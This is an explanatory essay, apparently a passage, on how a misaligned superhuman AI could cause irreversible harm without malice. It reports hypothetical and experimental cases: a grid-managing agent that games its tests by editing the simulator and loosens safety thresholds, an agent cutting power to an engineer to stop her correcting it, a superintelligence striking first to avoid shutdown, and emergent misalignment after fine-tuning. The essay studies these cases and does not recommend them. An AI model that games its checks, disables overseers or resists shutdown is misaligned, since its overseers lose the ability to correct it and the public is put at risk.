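# How a misaligned superhuman AI could cause irreversible harm without hostile intent

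## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers argue that an AI far more capable than humans could cause people permanent harm without hostile intent. They argue that it would only need to pursue, very competently, something other than what the people it works for want. Worry about losing control of machines is nearly as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The report also finds that experts today disagree widely, with some considering such outcomes implausible and others regarding even human extinction as a real possibility.

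*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical electricity company that puts a highly capable software agent in charge of the code that manages its grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. Both scores now look excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The tests give no independent protection because the agent is scored on passing them.

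The company is the agent's principal. A principal is a person or organisation that an AI system acts for and that has the right to direct it. The households and hospitals on the grid are not principals, even though they would lose power if the grid failed.

The outage count and the test results together form a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principals want, which they use to train or judge a system. Marklund and colleagues write $r^*$ for the value that the designer really places on each possible outcome, and $\hat r$ for the proxy's score. The agent learns how its environment behaves, that is, the probability $\rho^*(o\mid\pi)$ that a way of acting $\pi$ leads to an outcome $o$. It then picks

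$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho^*(o\mid\pi)\,\hat r(o).$$

The value to the company is $\sum_o \rho^*(o\mid\hat\pi)\,r^*(o)$. The true values $r^*$ affect the agent's choice only to the extent that $\hat r$ captures them, and $\hat r$ left out the purpose of the thresholds. The formula also has no term for hostile intent, meaning a desire to harm people for its own sake.

An objective is what a system's behaviour in fact steers towards, whether somebody wrote it down, the system learned it from data, or it arose by accident in training. In the grid case the objective is the proxy, because Marklund and colleagues set the problem up that way, but a system's objective can differ from its proxy. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored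 it and went to the old place. A system can have an objective in this sense without awareness, desire or explicit calculation. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, so a deployed system may not be explicitly maximising anything. They leave open whether it would still behave as if it were.

A system is misaligned if it has an objective that its principals would not endorse once they understood what that objective leads to. The condition about understanding matters because the company did ask for fewer outages, and it got them. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, which includes an early chatbot that occasionally threatened its users. The argument depends on the narrower sense, because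 occasional threats like these aren't directed at any outcome.

### The four steps

With these terms the argument comes to four claims:

1. The system's objective departs from what its principals would endorse on reflection.
2. The system is capable enough to reshape the world towards that objective.
3. The principals do not correct the system in time.
4. The principals cannot undo what the system has done.

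A critic can reject any one of these four steps and accept the other three. The conclusion is also less secure than each step seems on its own. For example, someone who gives each step a 70 per cent probability, given the steps before it, gives all four together a probability of about 24 per cent.

People who deny the first step can argue that principals will notice a bad proxy and repair it. Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can typically patch a reward function against any particular failure once they know about it. But they argue, with a theorem in support, that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

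In its full form, the second step concerns superhuman AI, meaning a system more capable than people at nearly all tasks, including planning and acting in the world. The grid case shows why capability matters. An agent that took random actions would struggle to get a single code change accepted, and the company's grid would stay roughly as it was. An agent needs skill to find out that thresholds cause most outages, change them, and then keep the simulator consistent with the change. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, and some of the sceptics they cite believe AI systems will never acquire them.

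Correction, in the third step, means stopping, changing or retraining the system. Other sceptics object mainly to this step, because they expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. In the grid example, an engineer who happened to compare this month's thresholds with last month's could quickly spot the problem and stop it. But the company normally relied on the simulator to detect such problems, and the agent has altered the simulator.

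Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. These largely overlap with the first three steps. None of them corresponds to the fourth, which the grid example doesn't establish either. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by how little value an outcome has, with a threshold somewhere between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best an agent could do while knowing nothing about its environment or the designer's preferences. For the utility, this is roughly the grid under its present human management. The lower baseline is roughly what a very capable agent would achieve while pursuing an objective unrelated to those preferences. A grid could fall below the threshold in January and be running normally by March, so a reader who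 accepts everything in the example still needs a separate reason to believe the harm would be permanent.

### What counts as irreversible

An outcome is irreversible if the principals cannot restore what they have lost with the means, knowledge and time they would have left. Whether an outcome is irreversible therefore depends on who has to do the restoring. If a blackout burns out a dozen large transformers, a company with spares can recover. The same damage might be beyond repair for a country that had also lost its engineers, its factories and the electricity to run them.

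It also distinguishes undoing harm from correcting the system that caused it. Resetting the thresholds and shutting the agent down within the hour would be a complete correction by the company's engineers, but anybody who had died when a hospital lost power would still be dead. Conversely, a system that nobody can stop may not yet have done anything that people couldn't put right.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, offer a way to sort events by how bad they are and how hard they are to halt. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how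 difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system and halting the process it has set off. They then distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events of maximal severity that are also permanent, such as human extinction.

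Stix and colleagues set the threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a 2011 United States government risk assessment. The threshold between bounded and strict loss of control is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were classified as bounded and four as strict. A blackout caused by the grid agent would probably count as bounded if it cost several billion dollars and engineers could eventually halt it.

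The scheme helps separate nuisances from disasters, but it measures less than its two axes suggest. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same damage estimate for both axes. Their graph therefore cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but endless. Persistence in their sense also differs from irreversibility, because it concerns whether the harm can be interrupted, like a row of dominoes stopped mid-fall, and not whether the damage can be undone. They take the absence of any scenario below $1.4 billion as a sign that the term does not apply to such small events. That seems weak evidence, since people who write disaster scenarios have little reason to describe a minor mishap in detail.

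### Loss of control in official definitions

Official bodies disagree on whether a loss of control has to be permanent. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this wording left open whether a case would count if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so the definition includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording and bases its emergency response plan on the difference between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible.

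The European Union's Code of Practice defines loss of control more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition, quoted from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, doesn't address whether humans can regain that ability. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. The Code mentions harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse only in a list of characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, that it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that this impact can spread at scale.

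Read literally, the Code's definition would cover the grid company's case as soon as the agent began changing thresholds against the company's wishes. Stix and colleagues note that it would also cover an AI agent that bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because such a small event could hardly have a significant impact on the EU market.

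Other definitions differ in what people must be unable to do. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes one from the Institute for Security and Technology that includes being unable to "revert the system to a previous safe state". For the grid, that would mean being unable to reinstall last month's code, which is a failure to correct the system, whether or not the damage can be repaired. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It concentrates on "unintentional" loss of control, meaning that the humans did not plan to lose control, whatever the AI intends.

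The argument depends on a definition close to the 2025 wording, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Even then, the loss may not be permanent, because people may still find a way.

Humanity could permanently lose control and still survive. Bengio and colleagues list the marginalisation of humanity and its extinction as separate outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that extinction or catastrophe need not follow even where regaining control is impossible, and it describes lasting outcomes that range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. The scheme of Stix and colleagues does not cover this range well, because all four of their strict scenarios are extinction scenarios and they set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain for their method. A future in which people live in reasonable comfort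 but can never again overrule the systems that run their economy would be as persistent as anything on their graph, but its damage would be hard to estimate in dollars.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in the ways people want. Many writers assume that the first leads to the second, often without explaining how. The paper also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption could take it away. For example, if an AI agent running a power grid caused a long blackout across a continent, it would govern nobody, but people might still be unable to run their own affairs. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can therefore accept all four steps of the argument, and evidence that people would survive is not enough to refute it.

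## Harm as an aim, as a means and as a side effect

The grid agent exposes hospitals to the risk of a blackout but gains nothing from one. A different agent could cause the same blackout because the blackout helped it achieve its goal, or because the damage was its goal. Different things would stop these agents. Some versions of the argument work even if the harm does not help the system.

Suppose first that the agent aims to cause harm. In the notation of the grid example, its score is then $\hat r = -r^*$, so an outcome scores higher the less it is worth to the designer. Such an agent would look for the most damaging blackout, and a quick repair would lower its score.

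Now suppose that the agent's only goal is a low outage count. An engineer has noticed the loose thresholds and is about to reset them, so the agent cuts the power to her control room. Here the harm is a means, because the agent harms her only to stop her from resetting the thresholds.

In the original example, harm is a side effect. Loosening the thresholds lowers the outage count but also raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Such a blackout would presumably add only one to the count, so the agent can accept some chance of it to avoid dozens of small outages.

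One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that everything goes as the agent planned, except that nobody is harmed. The agent that aimed at harm has failed. The plan of the agent that cut the power no longer works, because the engineer is still at work. The agent in the original example has lost nothing, because the harm was only a side effect of its plan.

### Intention in ethics and law

Moral philosophers use a similar test, called the doctrine of double effect. It sometimes permits a person to cause a harm that they foresee but do not aim at, if the good they are pursuing is important enough. Causing the same harm as a means to that good may still be wrong. The standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough painkiller to relieve the pain, knowing that the dose may shorten the patient's life. The doctrine puts harm as a means in the same class as harm as an aim, and is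 more lenient about side effects.

Criminal law is less lenient. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) drew mainly on English and American law to work out when an algorithm could count as intending something. Direct intent covers a person's aims and the steps necessary to achieve them. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, the agent that cuts off the engineer intends to disable her, whatever its final goal is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formally defines intention for AI agents, also counts instrumental goals as intended and excludes accidental side effects.

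Oblique intent covers side effects that a person knows to be virtually certain. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) uses an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales, in which somebody puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not want to kill the passengers, and the plan would work just as well if they all survived, but English law can still treat the killing as murder. The paper points out that without such a rule, any defendant could claim that the crime was only a side effect of something else. Its formal test for oblique intent does not refer to what the agent values. This could make the test easier to apply to AI systems, since an investigator would need to know what the system predicted but not exactly what it was aiming for.

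The grid agent would probably not meet this test, because a blackout is a serious risk but not nearly certain. A person who did the same thing would be reckless if they knowingly disregarded the risk, and perhaps negligent if it never occurred to them. Even recklessness could be hard to establish for some AI systems, because certain learning algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Ashton nevertheless expects algorithms to do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and to do them more often as side effects than as aims.

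### What "without hostile intent" covers

Writers who argue that a misaligned superhuman AI could cause irreversible harm often say that it would not intend to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a superintelligence "need not have hostile intentions towards humans". They worry mainly that it could harm people as a by-product of its goals, for example by consuming resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without bearing the ants any malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes much the same point when he says that an AI neither hates nor loves you.

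But Rendall and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to stop people from switching it off. They describe a standoff in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects to be shut down, so both may have reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Such a strike would be harm as a means rather than a side effect, and most people would call it hostile, just as they would call an invading army hostile without asking whether the soldiers hated anyone. "Without hostile intent" is therefore true of the whole argument only if hostile intent means wanting harm for its own sake. In the everyday sense, it is true only of side effects.

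In some versions of the argument, the harm is only a side effect. A system could use up or degrade something that people depend on while pursuing an objective that doesn't account for it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that reaches a catastrophic conclusion without relying on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use instrumental convergence to argue that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to disempower humanity as a means to almost any final goal, because it could then pursue that goal without interference.

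The difference matters most at the third step of the argument, where the principals fail to correct the system in time. Someone who relies on side effects alone has to explain why people don't stop the damage. Perhaps it happens too quickly, nobody recognises it, or people can no longer manage without the system. Harm as a means provides a different explanation, because the system has a reason to disable the people who could correct it. But this explanation requires more assumptions about the system, which must in some way anticipate that people will interfere and have a way to prevent this whose benefits to it outweigh the drawbacks.

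The absence of hostility doesn't protect people, whether the harm is a means or a side effect. If a system's objective gives no weight to people's welfare, the system has no reason to give up anything to protect them, so it will accept a side effect that kills them if avoiding it would set back the objective even slightly. If disabling people would help achieve the objective, that gives the system enough reason to do it. An objective that gave people's welfare enough positive weight would protect them, as would limits on what the system could do.

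The absence of hatred affects how bad the outcome could be. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure how catastrophic an outcome is against two baselines. The upper baseline is the world with no agent deployed, and the lower is a course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. They expect a wide gap between the two, because past human activity has improved the world in ways that an unrelated course of events would not. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the upper baseline.

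The worst case is lower than both. It is what a knowledgeable agent would achieve if it tried to make things as bad as possible. Marklund and colleagues compare people who cut down a rainforest with people who set out to torture the animals in it. Losing the forest is a catastrophe for the animals, but torture would be much worse. An indifferent agent would also stop once further harm brought it nothing, whereas a malicious one would go on looking for survivors. But an indifferent agent could still do permanent damage before it stopped.

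### Whether the system needs a mind

An AI need not have feelings about something to intend it in the legal sense. Ashton's requirements for intent include a model of how actions change the world, the ability to predict results, a plan, and a preference for some states over others, none of which he thinks requires a human brain. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that a misaligned AI must be conscious to be a threat. Developers train AI systems in increasingly complex strategic behaviour, whether or not the systems experience anything.

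Whether the argument needs real goals is harder to settle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume only that a future AI pursues goals "in some sense". If readers deny that current systems have goals, they reply that one can simply stipulate a goal-directed agent, since developers have strong incentives to build one. For harm as a side effect, the argument may need only a system whose behaviour reliably pushes the world in some direction and keeps doing so when circumstances change. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe the resulting danger as harm from misdirected competence. They distinguish it from the harm that systems do because they are bad at their tasks, such as when a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than others.

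Harm as a means requires more of a system than harm as a side effect, because the system's behaviour must respond to people as obstacles. One objection is that training might produce only rules of thumb, each triggered by particular situations, and no overall goal for the system to defend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is such a general and useful way to solve problems that any system with superhuman abilities would probably plan, even if its developers used a training method with no explicit planning. They add that rules of thumb can also lead a system to seek power, because training selects them for their usefulness.

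Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point about planning seems stronger than their point about rules of thumb. Training can select a rule for getting round human overseers only if something like an overseer stood in the way during training, whereas a planner could work out how to get round them in a new situation. They regard their case as credible but not yet established, and think settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

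### What it means to endorse an objective on reflection

Harm that the principals knowingly chose would not be a sign of misalignment. The test for misalignment is whether they would endorse the AI's objective once they understood what it led to, which differs from several simpler tests. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to give an AI system certain values from the question of which values it should have. He distinguishes several possible targets for alignment, including a person's instructions, intentions and preferences.

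In the grid example, the agent followed the company's instruction to reduce outages but went against its intention, which was to have a reliable grid. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* reports fairly wide agreement among technical researchers that AI systems should not follow instructions extremely literally. But the paper also warns that people's intentions can be faulty, however clearly they express them. For example, the company might sincerely intend to run the grid with no safety margin because nobody has told it what the margin is for.

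The company's present preferences, as revealed by its choices, would favour the agent. Its managers see a falling outage count and renew the contract. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), such preferences can mislead because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning adjusted to people's circumstances. For instance, a person who clicks on a link may not benefit from it or think it worthwhile.

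The managers' considered judgement is what they would conclude after seeing the old and new thresholds, the altered simulator and a fair estimate of the danger. Only this test can rule out an objective that everyone involved currently likes. But nobody can observe a considered judgement directly, and people may disagree about what a manager would conclude. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as vague and hard to put into practice. It proposes a narrower definition, in which values are the criteria people use to make choices, except criteria that merely serve some further purpose.

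The vagueness matters little for outcomes as extreme as extinction, which hardly any account of considered judgement would approve of, but it matters more for smaller mismatches. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that, on some common definitions, it would be unsurprising if AI systems were misaligned to some degree, but argues that the step from misalignment to the disempowerment of humanity needs misalignment in a much stronger sense. The reflective test does not supply this stronger sense by itself, since a company might refuse on reflection to endorse an assistant that wrote slightly too many emails.

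#### Principals who disagree or change their minds

Two towns might jointly own the grid, and one might accept more outages for cheaper electricity while the other would not. The agent's objective could then be misaligned for one town but not the other. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to deal with a single human operator, and argues that people need to agree collectively on the principles AI should follow. Gabriel suggests looking for fair principles that people with different values could support. If both towns accepted a fair procedure for settling such disputes, they could judge the agent's objective against the result of that procedure.

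Both towns would reject a permanent blackout, so their dispute doesn't affect the argument in the extreme case. Comfortable disempowerment is a harder case. Some people might decide, after careful thought, that they would rather live well under systems they could never overrule than live less well and stay in charge. The first step of the argument would then hold for some people but not for others.

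Agreement among principals also doesn't protect everyone else. If both towns agreed to cut off a third town that used the same lines, the agent would cut that town's power and still be aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this kind of danger as misuse, and they warn that a fully aligned system would pursue bad outcomes if the people directing it had thoughtless or malicious goals. Any hostility in such a case would come from the people directing the system.

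If people endorse an objective today and regret it in ten years because they have learned what it leads to, it was misaligned from the start, since they would have rejected it had they understood. If they regret it because their values have changed, it was aligned when they chose it. They may still be unable to reverse the result, so an aligned system can also cause irreversible harm.

People might also come to approve of an objective because the system had influenced their opinions. Counting this as endorsement on reflection would make little sense, because a system could then pass the test by changing its judges' opinions, much as the grid agent passed the company's tests by changing the simulator.

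### Training that produces something like malice

Training can also produce systems that seem to aim at harm. The simplest case comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked people to judge samples of text, used the answers to build a model of what people liked, and trained GPT-2 to score well on it. At one point a bug reversed a minus sign, so the training rewarded what it should have penalised. As Writer recounts in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the resulting model produced only sexually explicit text.

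This objective, produced by one wrong character, has the same form as the malicious objective at the start of this section, but with the learned score in place of the designer's true values. The case also suggests that the more accurately a proxy score captures what people care about, the worse its exact opposite becomes.

The same project also produced an ordinary bad proxy. OpenAI found that people who wanted to compare article summaries quickly could simply choose the one that copied from the original. This mismatch involved no malice and was probably harder to spot than a model that wrote only obscenities.

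#### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a less obvious route, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they used fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) to train models to write insecure code in response to requests that did not ask for it. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed misaligned preferences on matters unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not do it either if the training requests explained that the code was for a security course. The second comparison suggests that the context of the code mattered as well as its content.

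Other researchers have found the effect with different data and kinds of models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists bad medical advice and examples of reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in how developers score it. The rate of misaligned answers varies considerably. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0 to 40.7 per cent in one version of Meta's Llama model after training on risky financial advice.

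Such figures may overstate general misalignment. The usual test has eight open-ended questions, one of which is how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice may answer that one badly without being misaligned in general. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore excludes answers on the subject of the training data. The paper also notes that, in two widely used families of models, researchers have seen training on insecure code produce general misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming.

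Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes it to a kind of character that the model learned before fine-tuning, and locates this character in a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity. Suppressing these patterns during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that training finds a broadly misaligned solution more easily than one confined to the subject of the examples. *Knowingly Wrong* itself presents evidence that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment.

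Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that an evil persona explains emergent misalignment. They found that trained models showed more "evilness" on test questions that were closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one trained model to another.

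The persona experiments have the advantage of involving interventions in the model, whereas Li and colleagues' main result is a correlation. But the two groups used different set-ups, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that such differences are a problem across the field because they prevent researchers from properly testing one explanation against another.

It's also unclear how well developers can remove the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) refers to several methods that quickly realign a model. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers gave 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation to a model trained on insecure code. The model then produced almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When the researchers added a prompt that resembled the original coding task, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight questions, though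 with low probability.

#### Whether malice is the wrong worry

These experiments make it hard to dismiss malice as a distraction, since a reversed sign or a few thousand coding examples can produce something that resembles it. But the standard tests score a model's answers to questions, and praising dictators in conversation does not show that a model would work towards anyone's harm over weeks or months. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also cites an argument that such narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for a model's full training.

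The argument for irreversible harm doesn't depend on the answers to these questions, because it holds even if the system is indifferent. Tests for malice could give false reassurance about such a system, since an agent that cared only about its outage count could answer all eight questions without showing any malice. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, which requires no malice.

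Indifference and malice may nevertheless be connected, because training on examples of reward hacking can produce emergent misalignment. The grid agent's changes to the simulator are a form of reward hacking. If the company kept training the agent on a score that rewarded such tricks, it might go from caring only about outages to resembling an agent that wanted to do harm.

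## The case that a wrong objective would lead to permanent loss

People who think a misaligned AI could do permanent harm describe two main ways it could happen. In the sudden version, a very capable system acts before people can respond, and afterwards they cannot stop it. In the gradual version, people hand over their work and decisions to AI systems for years, until they can no longer take them back.

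### Machines that outpace the people in charge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early form of the sudden version in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory does what he asked, and the cost of the bottles he can't sell may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

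Wiener blamed the difference in speed between people and machines. He accepted that people might in principle understand everything a machine did, but they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished, too late for their criticism to help. A driver has the same problem when the car hits a wall before he can brake.

An off switch doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may work perfectly, but the patient cannot stand up because the brain gets no information about the body's position. The owner of the bottle factory could stop production on any day, but he doesn't know that he should. The boy in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice has the opposite problem. He can see that the broom he ordered to carry water is about to drown him, but he doesn't know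 the spell to stop it and, as Wiener remarked, might drown while looking for it in his master's library.

The most serious example in the article is nuclear war. Wiener thought that people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. The game's score is a proxy for what the country wants, and nobody can safely test that proxy in a real war.

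Wiener warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. Anyone who uses such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. His warning applies only to machines of this kind, and the bottle factory is not a very good example. Its owner may lose his business, but somebody else could buy the building and melt down the bottles.

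Wiener's evidence that machines could surpass their makers was an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener still expected the human brain to remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time. Samuel published a rebuttal later that year.

The machines in Wiener's examples pursue the objectives people gave them, and the people find out too late that those objectives were wrong. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* instead summarises him as warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives.

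### Paperclips and gorillas

Later writers argued that a much more capable system could do far worse than bankrupt its owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, pointed out that people are made of atoms that an indifferent AI could use for something else. He thought people tend to imagine an AI as a person, and so expect it to be kind to its makers or to resent them. Human kindness and resentment came from evolution, and an AI wouldn't have either by default.

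Yudkowsky also took Wiener's point about speed further, suggesting that an AI might think so quickly that people would have lost before they finished deciding to act. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. The practical difference is probably much smaller, because an AI system may need an enormous number of cycles for a single thought. It also has to wait for deliveries, construction work and experiments, however fast it thinks.

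The best-known example of indifference comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed it in 2003 and developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a superintelligent system whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips and the means of making them. Bostrom used the example to argue that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including one that people would find pointless, though he didn't expect anyone to build this particular system.

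Even if the paperclip goal were limited to exactly one million paperclips, Bostrom argued, the system could never be completely certain that it had made that number. If it maximised the probability of having met its target, it could keep using resources to check and recount. A system that stopped once it was 99 per cent sure would not have this particular reason to continue.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humans facing superhuman AI to gorillas. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether people could keep their autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

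Carlsmith calls the same comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Human power depends on culture and technology as well as individual intelligence, and one uneducated human alone in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee. He thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to shape human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI systems. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a less capable species can end up at the mercy of a more capable one, but provides little evidence about whether people would give the AI a bad objective.

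### Why the first attempt would have to succeed

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by building it, seeing how it fails and fixing the cause. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that this approach would not work for superhuman AI. Developers can test their methods for giving an AI the right objective on systems too weak to overpower people, but those methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If they fail, nobody will be able to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot bring back for repairs.

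Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to doubt that tests on weaker systems show how a stronger one would behave. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its objective directly, and they can't simply read the objective off the numbers afterwards. A stronger system would also have options that the weaker ones never had. If an assistant has never been able to disable its overseers, its good record doesn't show what it would do if it could.

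How much this matters depends on how quickly capabilities grow. If they grow slowly, developers may build many systems that can cause a serious accident but can't take over, and could learn from each accident. If capabilities grow very quickly, developers might go from harmless systems to ones that can take over, with little in between.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, thinks very fast progress is a real possibility once AI systems can do all the work of AI research (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Better algorithms would produce more and better automated researchers, who would find still better algorithms. He calls the evidence very uncertain, but thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power. If so, six months of it could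 bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano believes this would produce superintelligence. Without more robust alignment, he expects that people would permanently lose control of it, and that most people could die.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also worries about AI systems speeding up AI research, but he is more hopeful about learning from weaker systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His view assumes that much of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to far more capable ones,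 which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

Critics often ask how exactly a superhuman AI would defeat humanity, and even some people who are very worried find this hard to answer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company and its competitors were acting irresponsibly. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he wrote that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, but that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey.

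Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy to chess. An amateur who plays against the best chess program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. The analogy shows why someone could expect to lose without knowing how. But chess programs have a long record of beating people under fixed rules, and no AI system has a record of defeating humanity, so confidence that an AI would win has to come from the rest of the argument.

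### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each one a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining power over people.

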